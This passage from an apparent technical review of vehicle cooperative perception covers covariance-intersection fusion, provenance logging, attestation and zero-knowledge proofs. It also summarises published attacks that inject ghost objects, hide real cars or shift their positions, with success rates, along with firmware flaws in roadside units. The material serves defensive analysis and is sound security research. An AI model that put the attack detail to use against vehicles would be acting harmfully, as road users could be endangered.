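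Shan, Narula and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Probabilistic V2X Data Fusion Framework for Cooperative Perception*, describe how the same information can be counted more than once even without a roadside unit. If two stations keep exchanging and fusing their estimates as though they were independent, each receives its own information back as apparent confirmation. At ten messages a second, both can become very certain within a second without measuring anything new. Most of the earlier fusion methods the paper reviews assumed that the estimates were independent. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* treats every received message as a separate virtual sensor, but acknowledges that the sender may already have fused the data.

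### Covariance intersection

Covariance intersection merges estimates safely when the receiver does not know how much information they share. Let a and b be two estimates of the cyclist's position along the road, with error variances A and B. The receiver combines them as c = k·a + (1 − k)·b, and the variance of the result is

k²·A + (1 − k)²·B + 2k(1 − k)·Cov

Cov is the covariance of the two errors. It is 0 for independent estimates and equals A for exact copies, but the receiver does not know which applies. It can still calculate an upper limit, because for any numbers x and y and any ω between 0 and 1,

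(x + y)² ≤ x²/ω + y²/(1 − ω)

The right side minus the left side is a perfect square, so it cannot be negative. Putting the two weighted errors in place of x and y and taking the average shows that the variance is at most k²·A/ω + (1 − k)²·B/(1 − ω), whatever the covariance. Independent estimates with variances A/ω and B/(1 − ω) would give exactly this result. The receiver can therefore enlarge both variances in this way and apply the ordinary formula:

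1/C = ω/A + (1 − ω)/B

c = C·(ω·a/A + (1 − ω)·b/B)

For two copies with A = B = 1 m², 1/C = ω + (1 − ω) = 1, so the variance stays at 1 m² for every ω. The same weighting works for the probability of existence. A weighted average of two log-odds of 1.39 is still 1.39, so the probability stays at 0.8.

This caution makes the receiver overestimate its uncertainty when the sources really are independent. Combining two independent positions with variances of 1 m² should give a variance of 0.5 m², but the receiver continues to use 1 m². Its 95 percent margin is therefore 1.96 metres instead of 1.39, so it may leave more room around the cyclist than it needs to. Similarly, two independent detections at 0.8 stay at 0.8, when combining them should give 0.94.

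With a single coordinate, covariance intersection keeps the better estimate. It is more useful in two dimensions, where matrices replace the variances and the receiver chooses ω to make the uncertainty ellipse as small as possible. Suppose one camera faces north and another faces east, and each has a variance of 1 m² along its line of sight and 0.04 m² across it. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 0.077 m² in both directions, compared with 0.038 m² if the receiver could assume independence. The 0.077 m² is higher than each camera's variance across its line of sight but far lower than its variance along it.

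Shan and colleagues tested the protection against copies by fusing three estimates and then adding the third one ten more times, which did not change the result. Their main simulation shows how a receiver benefits from knowing that data are independent. Four vehicles and a roadside unit shared the positions of nine pedestrians. The roadside unit sent either individual detections or tracks, which combine measurements over time and may include other stations' data. The receiver merged tracks by covariance intersection and treated detections as independent.

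For pedestrians that only the roadside unit could detect, the standard deviation was 0.42 to 0.45 metres with tracks and 0.17 to 0.18 metres with detections. For pedestrians that the vehicle could detect with its own sensors, the difference between tracks and detections was only about a centimetre. These figures appear to be the receiver's calculated uncertainties, not measured errors. The pedestrians were also standing still. Shan and colleagues do not recommend that vehicles send only detections, because tracks also provide speed and direction and save radio capacity. A CPM may contain both, and the object format has no field that distinguishes them.

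Covariance intersection relies on senders to report their variances honestly. If one sender reports a false position with a variance of 0.01 m² and an honest sender reports a variance of 1 m², the method gives more weight to the false position. It also doesn't establish whether two reports concern the same object, so the receiver has to determine that first.

Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, measured how often this matching fails. They simulated a motorway with 60 vehicles per kilometre, on which an ego vehicle used covariance intersection to merge received objects with those from its own sensors. When half the vehicles shared data and errors were small, the ego vehicle found more than 97 percent of the vehicles within 300 metres. But its merged list also contained ghost objects, which the study defined as objects that matched no real vehicle to within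 5 metres.

Some of the ghosts came from the matching rules. The software never grouped two objects from the same sender, so after it matched one to an onboard detection, another nearby could remain as a separate vehicle. Raising the standard deviation of the senders' satellite positions from 0.5 to 2 metres lowered the share of real vehicles found by only about 2 percent, but produced many more ghosts. Mohammadisarab and colleagues also found that position errors for nearby vehicles grew with the number of senders, even among correctly matched objects, so extra reports can make perception worse without any of them being copies.

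### Source lists and limits on rebroadcasting

A receiver could be less cautious if each object came with a list of the measurements behind it. Each entry in this source list could name the original station, the sensor, the station's identifier for the object and the measurement time. The ego vehicle could then see that car C's report of the cyclist came from car A and count that observation only once.

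The lists would take up radio capacity. Each source would need 13 bytes: eight for a certificate digest, one for the sensor, two for the object identifier and two for the time. Todisco and colleagues count the same number for an object's basic information. Three sources would add 39 bytes. The receiver would also have to trust the relaying station's list unless that station forwarded the original signed messages, which are much larger. If several stations had exchanged a track for a while, its list could grow to include nearly every station nearby. The lists would show that two tracks share sources, but not how strongly their errors are correlated.

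Shan and colleagues considered broadcasting the communication history for this purpose and rejected it because the CPM format of the time had no suitable fields. The current object format allows extensions, so ETSI could add a source list in a later version.

A rule against rebroadcasting would require each station to send only what its own sensors had measured. Reports from different stations would then always be separate measurements, and the messages would need no new fields. The rule would have to cover the tracker as well as the message. If a car refines its estimate of a cyclist with a neighbour's report and then sends the result as its own detection, part of the neighbour's measurement goes out twice. An earlier design that Shan and colleagues describe avoids this by keeping local and received objects in separate lists, but then the neighbour's data cannot improve the car's own tracking.

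Such a rule would also give up the benefits of relaying, since information would travel only one hop and a vehicle without sensors could contribute nothing. ETSI's 2019 study lists six techniques for reducing repeated reports, based for example on how often others have reported an object or how far away those senders are. These techniques mainly save radio capacity and can suppress a genuine second observation.

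As a compromise using the existing fields, stations could be allowed to relay data if they always listed their sensors and marked relayed data as type 13. Receivers would then use covariance intersection for aggregated objects and the ordinary formula only for direct detections. The sensor list would have to become compulsory, and a dishonest station could still label a copy as a lidar detection.

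### When identifiers change

Privacy rules interrupt tracing even when every station labels its data correctly. When a vehicle switches pseudonyms and gives its objects new identifiers, ETSI also lets it renumber its sensors and temporarily omit their description, so that successive messages do not resemble each other.

When a car changes its identifiers, one car seems to a receiver to disappear and another to appear in the same place. Shan and colleagues' software stores, for each object, the station and object identifiers under which others have reported it. After the change, none of these match, so the software treats the car as a new station. A receiver that assumed independence could then count the same car as a second source and raise the probability that the cyclist exists from 0.8 to 0.94. With covariance intersection, the repeated report would not make the cyclist's position look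 more precise.

Source lists could weaken privacy. Suppose a car changes its pseudonym at noon while a roadside unit is using its data to track a cyclist. If the unit lists the old pseudonym as the source before noon and the new one afterward, anyone who receives both messages can guess that the two pseudonyms belong to the same car. The unit could replace the pseudonyms with short-lived numbers of its own and store which number stands for which pseudonym, but its operator would then have a record of which cars had passed.

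Several parties could restore the trail after an incident:

- The vehicle's owner or manufacturer could do so from the vehicle's own records, if it had stored which certificates it used and when.
- The European certificate authorities, or the linkage authorities in North America, could do so by combining their records.
- A roadside unit's operator could follow the car through the change on camera, as long as it stayed in view.

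None of this is necessary for a report that came directly from a roadside unit, because the unit can keep a stable identity. But if the unit merged other stations' reports, its operator cannot name the contributing pseudonyms unless the unit stored the incoming messages.

### After an incident

Suppose the ego vehicle brakes hard for a cyclist who was not there, and the car behind runs into it. To find out which report led to the braking, an investigator needs the messages that arrived, the object the software matched each report to, the state of that object when the planner acted, and the planner's reason for braking. The investigator can then rerun the software without a given report. If the vehicle no longer brakes, that report was necessary for the decision.

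This test can fail if the vehicle received two copies of the same measurement. Removing one may change nothing, because the other is still enough to cause the braking. The investigator has to remove all reports that stem from that measurement, and needs to know their provenance to identify them.

How far each kind of record can support such an investigation follows from what it stores. None of the fusion experiments above tested it.

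Signed logs come closest. The vehicle computes a hash of each record together with the previous hash, h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i), and signs the latest hash at intervals. Altering a record later changes every hash after it. At 900 messages a second and about 400 bytes each, the last 30 seconds of received CPMs take about 11 megabytes, so storage is not a serious obstacle. The vehicle must also keep the senders' certificates so that investigators can check the signatures. A log of received messages shows only what arrived, so it must also include the matching and planning steps to show why the vehicle braked. Even then, faulty software can write a wrong record before the vehicle signs it.

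Event data recorders in ordinary cars store a few seconds of data such as speed, braking and accelerator position around a crash. They can show that the ego vehicle braked 1.8 seconds before the impact, but not why. They normally save data only after a jolt that resembles a crash, so hard braking without a collision may leave no record. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a log of events such as emergency manoeuvres and requests for the driver to take over. This log can show that the automated system was driving and began an emergency manoeuvre, but the regulation does not require it to include the received objects.

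**Ledger-based proposals** add an append-only record, with copies held by several organisations. Storing every CPM there would be impractical, so a workable design would store one hash for each batch of a vehicle's log. An investigator could then check that the log existed by a certain time and that nobody, including the manufacturer, had replaced it since. This is useful if the manufacturer is a party to the dispute, although an independent timestamping service could provide much the same proof. The ledger cannot show that a report was true or that the planner used it, so the investigator still needs the vehicle's detailed log.

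A laboratory test by Shan and colleagues shows that tracing an object to its sensors can be hard even in a controlled setting. An automated vehicle slowed for a pedestrian at a crossing without using its own perception, so it must have relied on received data. Another vehicle and a roadside unit both reported the pedestrian, and the automated vehicle merged their reports into one object. But the other vehicle was also receiving the roadside unit's messages and sharing its own fused results. The merged object alone therefore does not show whether the automated vehicle was responding to two observations or to one roadside detection that arrived by two routes.

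## Evidence about the sender's hardware, software and computations

Tracing the report of the oncoming car to the roadside unit's lidar is of little use if somebody has replaced the software that turns lidar points into a CPM. The unit still signs the false messages in the normal way, and their sensor list looks the same as before.

### Flaws in roadside units on the market

Some commercial roadside units have had flaws that make this possible. NIST's *CVE-2025-25734 Detail* (2025) describes a flaw in three firmware versions of two Kapsch TrafficCom models that let an attacker run any code during start-up without logging in. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-25735 Detail* (2025), the same units lacked write protection for a memory chip, so software already running on a unit could alter the chip's contents. *CVE-2025-25733* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, adds that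 someone with physical access could also alter them. Such chips usually hold firmware, the software that starts a device, and altered firmware can remain after the operating system is reinstalled.

None of these entries reports an attack on a unit in service. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-25734* (2025) rates the start-up flaw as medium severity, 6.8 out of 10, but such general scores do not reflect how many cars depend on the device. *Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree* (Mollah, Wang and Fang, 2025) compares a compromised roadside unit to an insider, and warns of outdated firmware and of tampering with the neural networks that such units run.

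### Protected keys and measured boot

The simplest hardware defence is to keep the private key in a security chip. The chip generates the key, never releases it, and signs the hashes that the main processor sends. An attacker who takes over the processor cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere, or keep using it after the operator repairs the unit. Until the repair, the attacker can still have false CPMs signed, because the chip receives only a hash and cannot check the content.

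Secure boot addresses the software itself. Each program in the start-up sequence checks the next one and stops if the check fails. In measured boot, the sequence continues but leaves a record. Before starting a program, the unit computes its hash and adds it to a register in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a common type of security chip:

R_new = H(R_old, H(program))

Software can extend this register but cannot set it to a chosen value. Suppose the roadside unit loads a boot program, an operating system and the perception software, in that order. If an attacker has replaced the operating system, the register takes a different value, and loading the genuine perception software afterwards does not restore the expected value. The unit can measure the file that contains the neural network's weights in the same way.

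The record is only as reliable as the code that takes the first measurement. An attacker who can rewrite that code can make it record the hash of the genuine firmware instead of the hash of the altered firmware, so designers try to put the code in memory that nobody can change. Measuring programs as they load also misses attacks that alter a program in memory while it runs.

### Remote attestation

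The measurements are useful to others only if they can check them from a distance. Remote attestation is evidence, rooted in hardware, of what software a distant device is running. Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues (2022), in *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified*, describe three roles: an attester provides evidence, a verifier assesses it, and a relying party acts on the result. With a roadside unit as the attester, the process could work as follows:

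1. The verifier sends the roadside unit a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The unit's TPM signs the measurements together with the nonce.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, so the unit cannot pass off an old recording as new evidence. It then compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
4. The verifier gives its verdict to the relying party, which decides whether to use the unit's data.

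The ego vehicle would be the relying party, but it does not have time to complete this exchange with every sender it meets. Instead, the operator's server could check each roadside unit regularly, and the certificate authority could issue short-lived certificates only to units that pass. Version 2.1.1 of the CPM has no field for the result of this check.

Every software update changes the hashes. If a unit installs an update before the verifier's list includes it, the unit fails verification even though nothing is wrong with it. For vehicles, evidence signed with a key unique to one chip would also harm privacy by linking all of a car's pseudonyms. Ménétrey and colleagues describe an Intel scheme in which the verifier checks the signature against a group's public key without learning which member signed.

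A successful attestation shows that the unit loaded approved software, but that software may still perform badly. A unit passes attestation every time even if its detector was trained mostly on daytime images and often misses pedestrians at night, or if its camera has turned by one degree.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor and its memory that the ordinary operating system cannot read or alter. The processor measures the program loaded there and produces signed evidence, which a verifier checks before sending the program any secrets. If the secrets include the key for signing CPMs, altered software elsewhere on the roadside unit could no longer get its own messages signed, as it still could if the key were protected only by a key chip.

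Fitting a perception system into a trusted execution environment is difficult. Ménétrey and colleagues report that most versions of Intel's SGX have 93.5 megabytes of protected memory and slow down when a program needs more. A detector with 50 million four-byte parameters takes up 200 megabytes. Newer server processors allow up to 512 gigabytes but omit some protection against physical attacks, which is a serious drawback for equipment in a roadside cabinet. Arm's TrustZone-A, which is common in consumer devices, has no built-in remote attestation, although researchers have designed extensions that add it.

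A program inside SGX cannot access hardware directly, so the operating system outside has to deliver the camera images. An attacker who controls that operating system can substitute earlier images of an empty road. The program then analyses them correctly and signs a CPM that leaves out an oncoming car. A secure connection from the camera would prevent this substitution, but it would not prevent an attacker from aiming false laser signals at a lidar.

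An attacker may also be able to infer secrets through side channels, such as a program's timing, memory use or power consumption, without reading its memory. An attacker who learns the signing key this way can sign false CPMs on any computer, and one who learns the attestation key can produce valid evidence for software that isn't running.

### The attestation envelope

Attestation evidence also goes out of date, since a verdict from two seconds ago does not cover a change made one second ago. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, studied how this aging affects decisions with a physical deadline. Their test case was signal priority for emergency vehicles, not object sharing. An approaching vehicle requests a green light, and the roadside unit must decide before the vehicle arrives. The unit checks whether it recognizes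 the vehicle and whether its own software has passed attestation.

The experiment was a hardware-in-the-loop test, meaning real equipment responded to a simulated situation. The CARLA simulator provided the vehicle's distance and speed. A microcontroller acted as the vehicle's radio unit, and a computer with a TPM acted as the roadside unit. Linux software measured the files on that computer, and a program called Keylime compared the measurements with an approved list.

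A decision has to satisfy two margins:

response margin = D − (t_d − t_r)

freshness margin = F − (t_d − t_a)

D is the time until the vehicle arrives, calculated as distance divided by speed. The vehicle sends its request at t_r, the unit decides at t_d, and the evidence dates from t_a. F is the greatest acceptable age of the evidence, which the researchers set equal to D. The response margin is D − (t_d − t_r), and the freshness margin is F − (t_d − t_a). For example, a vehicle 100 metres away at 80 km/h arrives in 4.5 seconds. If the decision takes 0.5 seconds and the evidence was one second old at the request, the response margin is 4 seconds and the freshness margin is 3 seconds. With the same timings, a vehicle 20 metres away at 110 km/h arrives in 0.65 seconds, so the response margin is 0.15 seconds but the freshness margin is −0.85 seconds.

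The unit either permits the request or refuses it because of an integrity failure, stale evidence or a late decision. If more than one reason applies, it gives the first in that order. An ordinary yes-or-no check would accept stale evidence without flagging it.

The researchers evaluated 60 combinations of distance, speed and evidence age, using 50 measured decision times. They counted a combination as usable if at least 95 percent of those times met both margins. With new evidence every two seconds, 46 of the 60 combinations, or 76.7 percent, were usable. Stale evidence caused all 14 refusals.

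| Interval between attestations | Usable combinations out of 60 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 54 |
| 1 second | 52 |
| 2 seconds (configured value) | 46 |
| 5 seconds | 35 |
| 10 seconds (longest the verifier tolerates) | 24 |

The system reported no late decisions, for two reasons. The slowest measured decision took 624 milliseconds, and even the tightest case allowed 654. Nikou and colleagues also point out that, because F was equal to D, any late decision would have had stale evidence and been reported as stale instead.

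The choice of F also largely determines what share of cases is usable. The paper considers a fixed limit equally acceptable, and its figures show that a limit of ten seconds would have made all 60 combinations usable at the two-second interval. Such a limit would be reasonable against an attacker who altered the software a week earlier, but it would leave more time for one who alters it just before the request. The right value for shared object lists therefore depends on how quickly an attacker could change a unit's software unnoticed, which the experiment did not measure.

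The evidence ages were calculated values, because the verifier's timestamps were accurate only to a second. Messages also travelled over an ordinary network instead of V2X radio. In a separate test, the system detected a modified file at the next measurement. However, the verifier and the decision software ran on the computer they were checking, so an attacker in full control of it could suppress or ignore the verdict. Nikou and colleagues suggest moving the verifier to another machine or having the signal controller obtain the verdict independently.

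### Zero-knowledge proofs and Hermes' Seal

A zero-knowledge proof covers a single calculation rather than the software on a device, as attestation does. It lets a sender convince a receiver that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. For example, a car could prove that its speed is below 50 km/h without disclosing the speed. An honest sender can always produce a valid proof of a true statement, and the chance that a dishonest sender produces one for a false statement is negligible.

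To build such a proof, a developer first writes the calculation as a circuit, a fixed set of additions and multiplications on whole numbers. Decimals are scaled to whole numbers, so a confidence of 0.75, for example, becomes 75. The sender enters its public and private values and computes a short proof, which the receiver can check without repeating the calculation. Some proof systems require the sender and receiver to exchange several messages, so broadcasts need a non-interactive system, in which every receiver can check the same proof.

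In *Hermes' Seal*, Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues (2026) designed a system of this kind for vehicles and roadside units. In their main example, a car detects a stop sign and broadcasts the sign's position with a proof that the car is far enough away to stop. The safe distance is d = v·t + v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, t the reaction time, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 13.4 m/s, with a reaction time of one second and a friction coefficient of 0.75, the safe distance is 25.6 metres.

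The published circuit proves less than this description suggests. It checks that the object's class is "stop sign" and that the car's stated distance is at least the stated safe distance. The car supplies both distances as public inputs. The private speed and position go into a commitment rather than the comparison. The commitment is a hash that fixes their values so that an authority can demand them in a later audit. If the car's detection confidence is below the threshold, the output is "safe" whatever the distances are. The circuit also does not test the sign's stated position, which a following car would use. The speed may not stay secret, since anyone who knows the reaction time and friction coefficient can calculate it from the safe distance.

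On a laptop-class graphics processor with 8 gigabytes of memory, producing a proof took 8 milliseconds, 3 to prepare the private values and 5 to generate the proof itself. Verification took 1 millisecond. An optimised version without the graphics processor needed 18 milliseconds to produce a proof and 3 to verify it. These times would be practical for a single statement, but a separate proof for each of 20 objects would take 160 milliseconds on the graphics processor, longer than the shortest interval between CPMs. On the busy motorway described earlier, checking one proof in each of 900 messages a second would occupy the graphics processor 90 percent of the time. Each proof is about 128 bytes, which would add a third to a 397-byte CPM, not counting the proof's public inputs.

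The proof system, Groth16, needs a trusted setup. An authority generates the keys for making and checking proofs, and must then destroy the secret numbers it used. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs of false statements, and every receiver would accept them. Several organisations could share the setup to reduce this risk. Other proof systems avoid a separate setup for each circuit, but their proofs are usually larger.

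Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that Hermes' Seal does not prove that the model ran on real sensor data. A dishonest car can invent a detection, enter it into the circuit and obtain a valid proof. Yet their protocol has the receiver treat information with a valid proof as "validated truth", which goes well beyond what the proof supports. To fix this, they propose running the perception software in a trusted execution environment, but false sensor inputs would remain a problem.

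In a second example, a car proves how well its detector performed on a set of test images without disclosing its detections. In the trial, 15 of 16 detections were right, but the detector missed one of five safety-critical objects, so the car could prove only that the detector had failed. Generating the proof took 87 milliseconds. However, the correct answers are among the public inputs, so, as in the first example, a dishonest car could copy them instead of running its detector.

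### Proving a whole neural network

A proof that covered the detector itself would close part of this gap, but it would take far longer to produce. Hasan and colleagues cite 20 to 30 seconds for a proof of one image-classification network with the zkCNN system, and up to eight hours with an older system, vCNN. In 20 seconds, the oncoming car in the turning scene would travel 300 metres. The networks and computers differ, so these proof times show only the scale of the problem.

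*ZKTorch* (2025) can prove the computations of every model in a standard benchmark for smaller devices, including the object detector RetinaNet. The tests used a server with 4 terabytes of memory, 64 times as much as the computer in the Hermes' Seal experiment. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), an overview from November, still identifies proof generation as the bottleneck, while verification takes milliseconds to seconds. Slow proofs could be useful after a collision, when a manufacturer wants to show, without disclosing its model, that the model produced a logged detection from a stored image.

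According to the same overview, a proof certifies a detection only if it links the model, the input and the computation. For a roadside unit, that would require the camera to sign each image. Even a complete proof would certify a wrong detection, such as a pedestrian that the detector mistakenly recognised in an advertisement.

### Proving that two observers saw the same car

An earlier design avoids neural networks altogether. Tao, Javanmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof of Traffic*, let two observers prove that they identified the same vehicle without publishing its number plate. It works in four steps:

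1. Each observer reads the vehicle's plate with a camera and receives its pseudonym by radio.
2. It hashes the plate and the pseudonym together and uses the result as a private key.
3. It signs its own pseudonym with this key and adds the signature to a CPM.
4. A receiver calculates the public key from each signature. If two observers' public keys match, both knew the same plate and pseudonym.

Tao and colleagues simulated a day of traffic in Luxembourg, with more than 8,000 vehicles on the road at peak. Depending on the time of day, about 80 to 96 percent of the vehicles reported by others eventually received a second proof, and 80 percent of these proofs came within two seconds. Sending proofs every three seconds raised each vehicle's data rate by 25 percent, from 6 to 7.5 kbit/s. The simulation assumed that every vehicle had a radio and that cameras recognised plates reliably, so the share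 of vehicles confirmed would be lower in mixed traffic.

The proof establishes that the vehicle exists, but it contains no position or time of observation, so a dishonest observer can attach a genuine proof to a false position or keep using it after the vehicle has left. The method does not work for pedestrians and cyclists, because they have no number plates, and it cannot prove that a stretch of road is empty.

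Number plates are also easy to guess. A listener who knows the pseudonym can try plates until one produces the observed public key, which reveals whose car it is. Tao and colleagues suggest using a deliberately slow hash function to hinder this. If each guess took a tenth of a second, trying ten million plates would take one processor core almost 12 days. With 24 cores it would take about 12 hours, which is the expected lifetime of a pseudonym in the simulation.

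Two cooperating attackers can also agree on an invented plate and pseudonym and confirm each other's ghost object. A single car with several valid pseudonyms could do the same, a problem Tao and colleagues leave unsolved. In their design, the receiver's planner uses a reported vehicle only after a second proof arrives. If only the roadside unit can see the oncoming car, its correct report never reaches the planner.

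## What false reports do to perception and driving

Waiting for a second proof reduces the risk that a receiver will act on a false report, but it also makes the receiver lose some correct reports. The harm a false report does depends on how the rest of the vehicle's software handles the error.

### From a report to the brakes

A conventional automated vehicle handles a report in five steps. Fusion merges it with the vehicle's own detections. Tracking links the detections over time and gives each object a speed and direction. Prediction extends each track a few seconds into the future. Planning compares these predicted paths with the vehicle's own intended route. Control operates the brakes and accelerator.

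A ghost object is a reported object that does not exist. It typically makes the ego vehicle brake or wait unnecessarily, which endangers the traffic behind it. If the ego vehicle brakes to a stop, a driver who follows one second behind and needs 1.5 seconds to react will hit it, assuming both cars can brake equally hard. A removal hides a real object from the receiver, so the ego vehicle brakes late or not at all. Shifting the reported position of a real car can have either effect. A shift towards the ego vehicle's path looks like a car cutting in, and a shift away can make an obstacle seem to be outside the lane.

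Tracking suppresses many short errors. In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a tracker running at 30 frames a second that deletes an established object only after 60 consecutive missed detections, or two seconds. A half-second removal would therefore have little effect on the track of a car the receiver was already following. In the turning scene, however, the ego vehicle has never detected the oncoming car, so it has no track to continue and the removal works immediately.

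Prediction can make a small error larger. Suppose a car is driving straight ahead in the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side. In three reports, 0.1 seconds apart, a false sender reports it as 0.17, 0.33 and 0.5 metres closer to the ego vehicle than it is. Software that used only these positions would calculate a sideways speed of 1.7 m/s. It would predict that the car will be another 3.3 metres closer two seconds later, which is in the ego vehicle's lane. A real tracker also uses the earlier positions, which show no sideways movement, so its estimate includes only part of the false speed.

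### Ghosts and removals in the 2023 experiments

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023; published at USENIX Security 2024) provided the baseline for later work. Its introduction gives a count of 211 traffic scenarios, while its evaluation describes 300 simulated test cases for adding ghost objects and 300 for removing real ones. In each case, three to five vehicles shared lidar data for one second, and one of them falsified its data. The target was always within 30 metres of the victim.

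| Data shared | Ghost created | Real object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points (early fusion) | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Features (intermediate fusion) | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Object lists (late fusion) | 98.7% | 0.3% |

A ghost counted as a success if the victim detected a box that overlapped the chosen place at all, and a removal counted if no detected box overlapped the real object. The ghost test is lenient, since a box that barely touches the chosen place may not affect driving.

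The last row matters most for CPMs and SDSMs. A sender can invent an object by adding just one entry. Removal almost always failed because a sender can leave an object off its own list but cannot delete it from anyone else's, and some honest vehicle usually reported the target too. The 0.3 percent figure for removal therefore does not show that the turning scene is safe. If the roadside unit is the only station that can see the oncoming car, leaving out one entry removes the car completely.

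The false data hardly affected the victim's perception outside the target area, where average precision fell by less than 4 percentage points. In the same study, a reproduction of an older attack with no particular target area filled each frame with an average of 56 false objects, many of them off the road or facing the wrong way. Such a scene is easy to recognise as faulty, unlike one with a single plausible extra car.

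The attacks also worked on pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians were the easiest to remove, because they return few laser points and detectors assign them low confidence scores even without an attack. A second attacker added only about 5 percentage points to the success rate in early fusion and 2 in intermediate fusion.

To find out how a driving system would react, the researchers took three Lincoln cars to Mcity, a test town at the University of Michigan. The cars carried lidar, satellite positioning, V2X radios and Apollo, Baidu's automated-driving software. The researchers recorded eight five-second scenes with the cars, then applied the attacks to the recordings.

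In one scene, the victim was turning right on green, and the attacker was too far away to place a convincing ghost directly in front of it, so the attacker invented a moving car whose path would cross the victim's. With shared lidar points, the ghost appeared in 76 percent of frames, and Apollo stopped to give way to it. In another scene, the victim was pulling out of a parking place while a car approached from behind. The attack hid that car for the first 45 of 50 frames. The car reappeared with half a second of the recording left, and Apollo reported a collision.

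Both the stop and the collision happened in software, and no car braked for a false object on the test track. Because the sensor data were recorded, the victim's reaction could not change what the sensors measured next. The tests still show that a production-style planner would act on false objects, and that hiding a real object can cause a collision even if the object reappears before impact.

### A car removed during a left turn

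In CARLA, Liu and colleagues simulated a situation very similar to the turning scene. A vehicle turned left without a protecting signal while other traffic limited its view of an oncoming car. The researchers kept the oncoming car out of the turning vehicle's obstacle input throughout the turn, and the two cars crashed.

This was a single run, and the researchers deleted the car directly instead of sending a false message. It therefore shows the effect of a complete and lasting removal, but not how often an attacker could achieve one.

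The scenario is still useful because it tests an argument about hidden areas. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) argues that errors placed in a victim's blind spots are hard to detect but rarely dangerous, since the hidden objects tend to be far away or several lanes over. In the paper's example, the nearest false detection was more than 20 metres from the victim. That may be typical of ordinary driving, but a left turn is an exception because an oncoming car at 15 m/s covers 20 metres in 1.3 seconds, less time than many turns take.

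### Small shifts of real cars

The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues focuses on cars that the victim can detect with its own sensors. The attacker changes the features it shares so that the victim detects a nearby car slightly out of place, without inventing or deleting any objects. The 2023 study, which two of the same researchers worked on, measured success one frame at a time and examined the effect on later steps mostly through case studies.

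The first tests used single frames, with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres and rotations of up to 10 degrees. The score was the area shared by the detected box and the intended false one, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A box displaced by a quarter of its length along its direction of travel scores 0.6. With a required score of 0.5, the attack succeeded in 75 to 94 percent of cases on three fusion models with simulated data, and in 76 percent on data recorded by real vehicles. With a required score of 0.7, success on the simulated data fell to between 34 and 57 percent.

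The detector's average confidence dropped by no more than 0.11, so its confidence in the displaced car was nearly as high as in the real one. Using a different network from the attacker's did not protect the victim either. In one test with two different designs, the attack succeeded 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent when both vehicles used the same design.

The driving tests used smaller shifts. The attacker moved the target over three frames, by at most 0.5 metres in any frame, which is too little for most existing defences to detect. The tests applied these shifts to recorded traffic and passed the results through a tracker and a predictor. A case counted as dangerous if the target's predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim, close enough to trigger emergency braking in common driving software.

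The shifts added up to about 1.4 metres of tracking error, which the predictor typically enlarged to between 3 and 5 metres. In the simulated dataset, 19 to 50 percent of cases were dangerous, depending on the fusion model and how much the attacker knew about the victim's software. In the real-world dataset, 7 to 11 percent were. Part of the difference is probably due to the real cars having more room between them. Without an attack, the average predicted distance between the two cars was about 4.6 metres in the simulated recordings and 7.1 metres in the real ones.

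Large prediction errors were not always dangerous. Against one fusion model, an attacker with full knowledge of the victim's predictor moved the target's predicted path closer to the victim in only 45 percent of cases. In one failed case, the predicted path was off by more than 6 metres but curved away from the victim. In another, the target was crossing at a right angle, so a small shift barely changed its predicted direction. In a third, the tracker smoothed out almost all of the shift.

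Recorded traffic cannot react to the vehicle, so the researchers also ran closed-loop simulations in CARLA, in which the vehicle's reaction changes the scene it perceives next. One vehicle ran the full driving software, and a second supplied the false data.

In the first set of 12 runs, the attacker shifted a car from the next lane towards the victim's. The victim braked on a clear road in nine of them. On average it lost 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second. Passengers and following drivers would notice that deceleration, about 3.3 m/s², but it is less than half of what a car can achieve on a dry road. In the worst run, the victim slowed from about 22 to 6.5 km/h.

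In the second set of 10 runs, a stopped car slightly blocked the lane, and the attacker shifted its reported position out of the way. The victim braked late in four runs, with the time to collision falling from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. In the worst run, it fell to 0.1 seconds while the victim was still travelling at 22 km/h. The paper also illustrates two impacts, at 13.5 and 12.3 km/h.

At 22 km/h, the 1.5-second threshold leaves a car about 9 metres, enough to stop with a gentle deceleration of 2 m/s². At 50 km/h it leaves 21 metres, and the car would need 4.6 m/s². The 40 percent figure therefore measures delayed decisions, some of which led to collisions. The samples are also small. By a standard statistical estimate, nine out of 12 is compatible with a true rate of 47 to 91 percent, and four out of 10 with 17 to 69 percent. On some roads where the victim had braked, it did not react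 the same way when the researchers repeated the run.

The paper's abstract states that the attack triggers dangerous behaviour such as needless hard braking "in up to 50% of scenarios", but the paper does not explain why this differs from the 75 percent. The 50 percent appears to be the highest share of dangerous cases in the recorded traffic, where danger was judged from a predicted distance and no vehicle actually braked. The 75 percent is based on counting simulated cars that braked.

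The runs in which the attack failed show where the rest of the driving software can stop an attack. In one, the false cut-in was far enough ahead that the planner ignored it. In another, the attacker altered only every second frame, so the stopped car reappeared in its true place in the unaltered frames, early enough for the victim to brake.

### How an honest vehicle passes an error on

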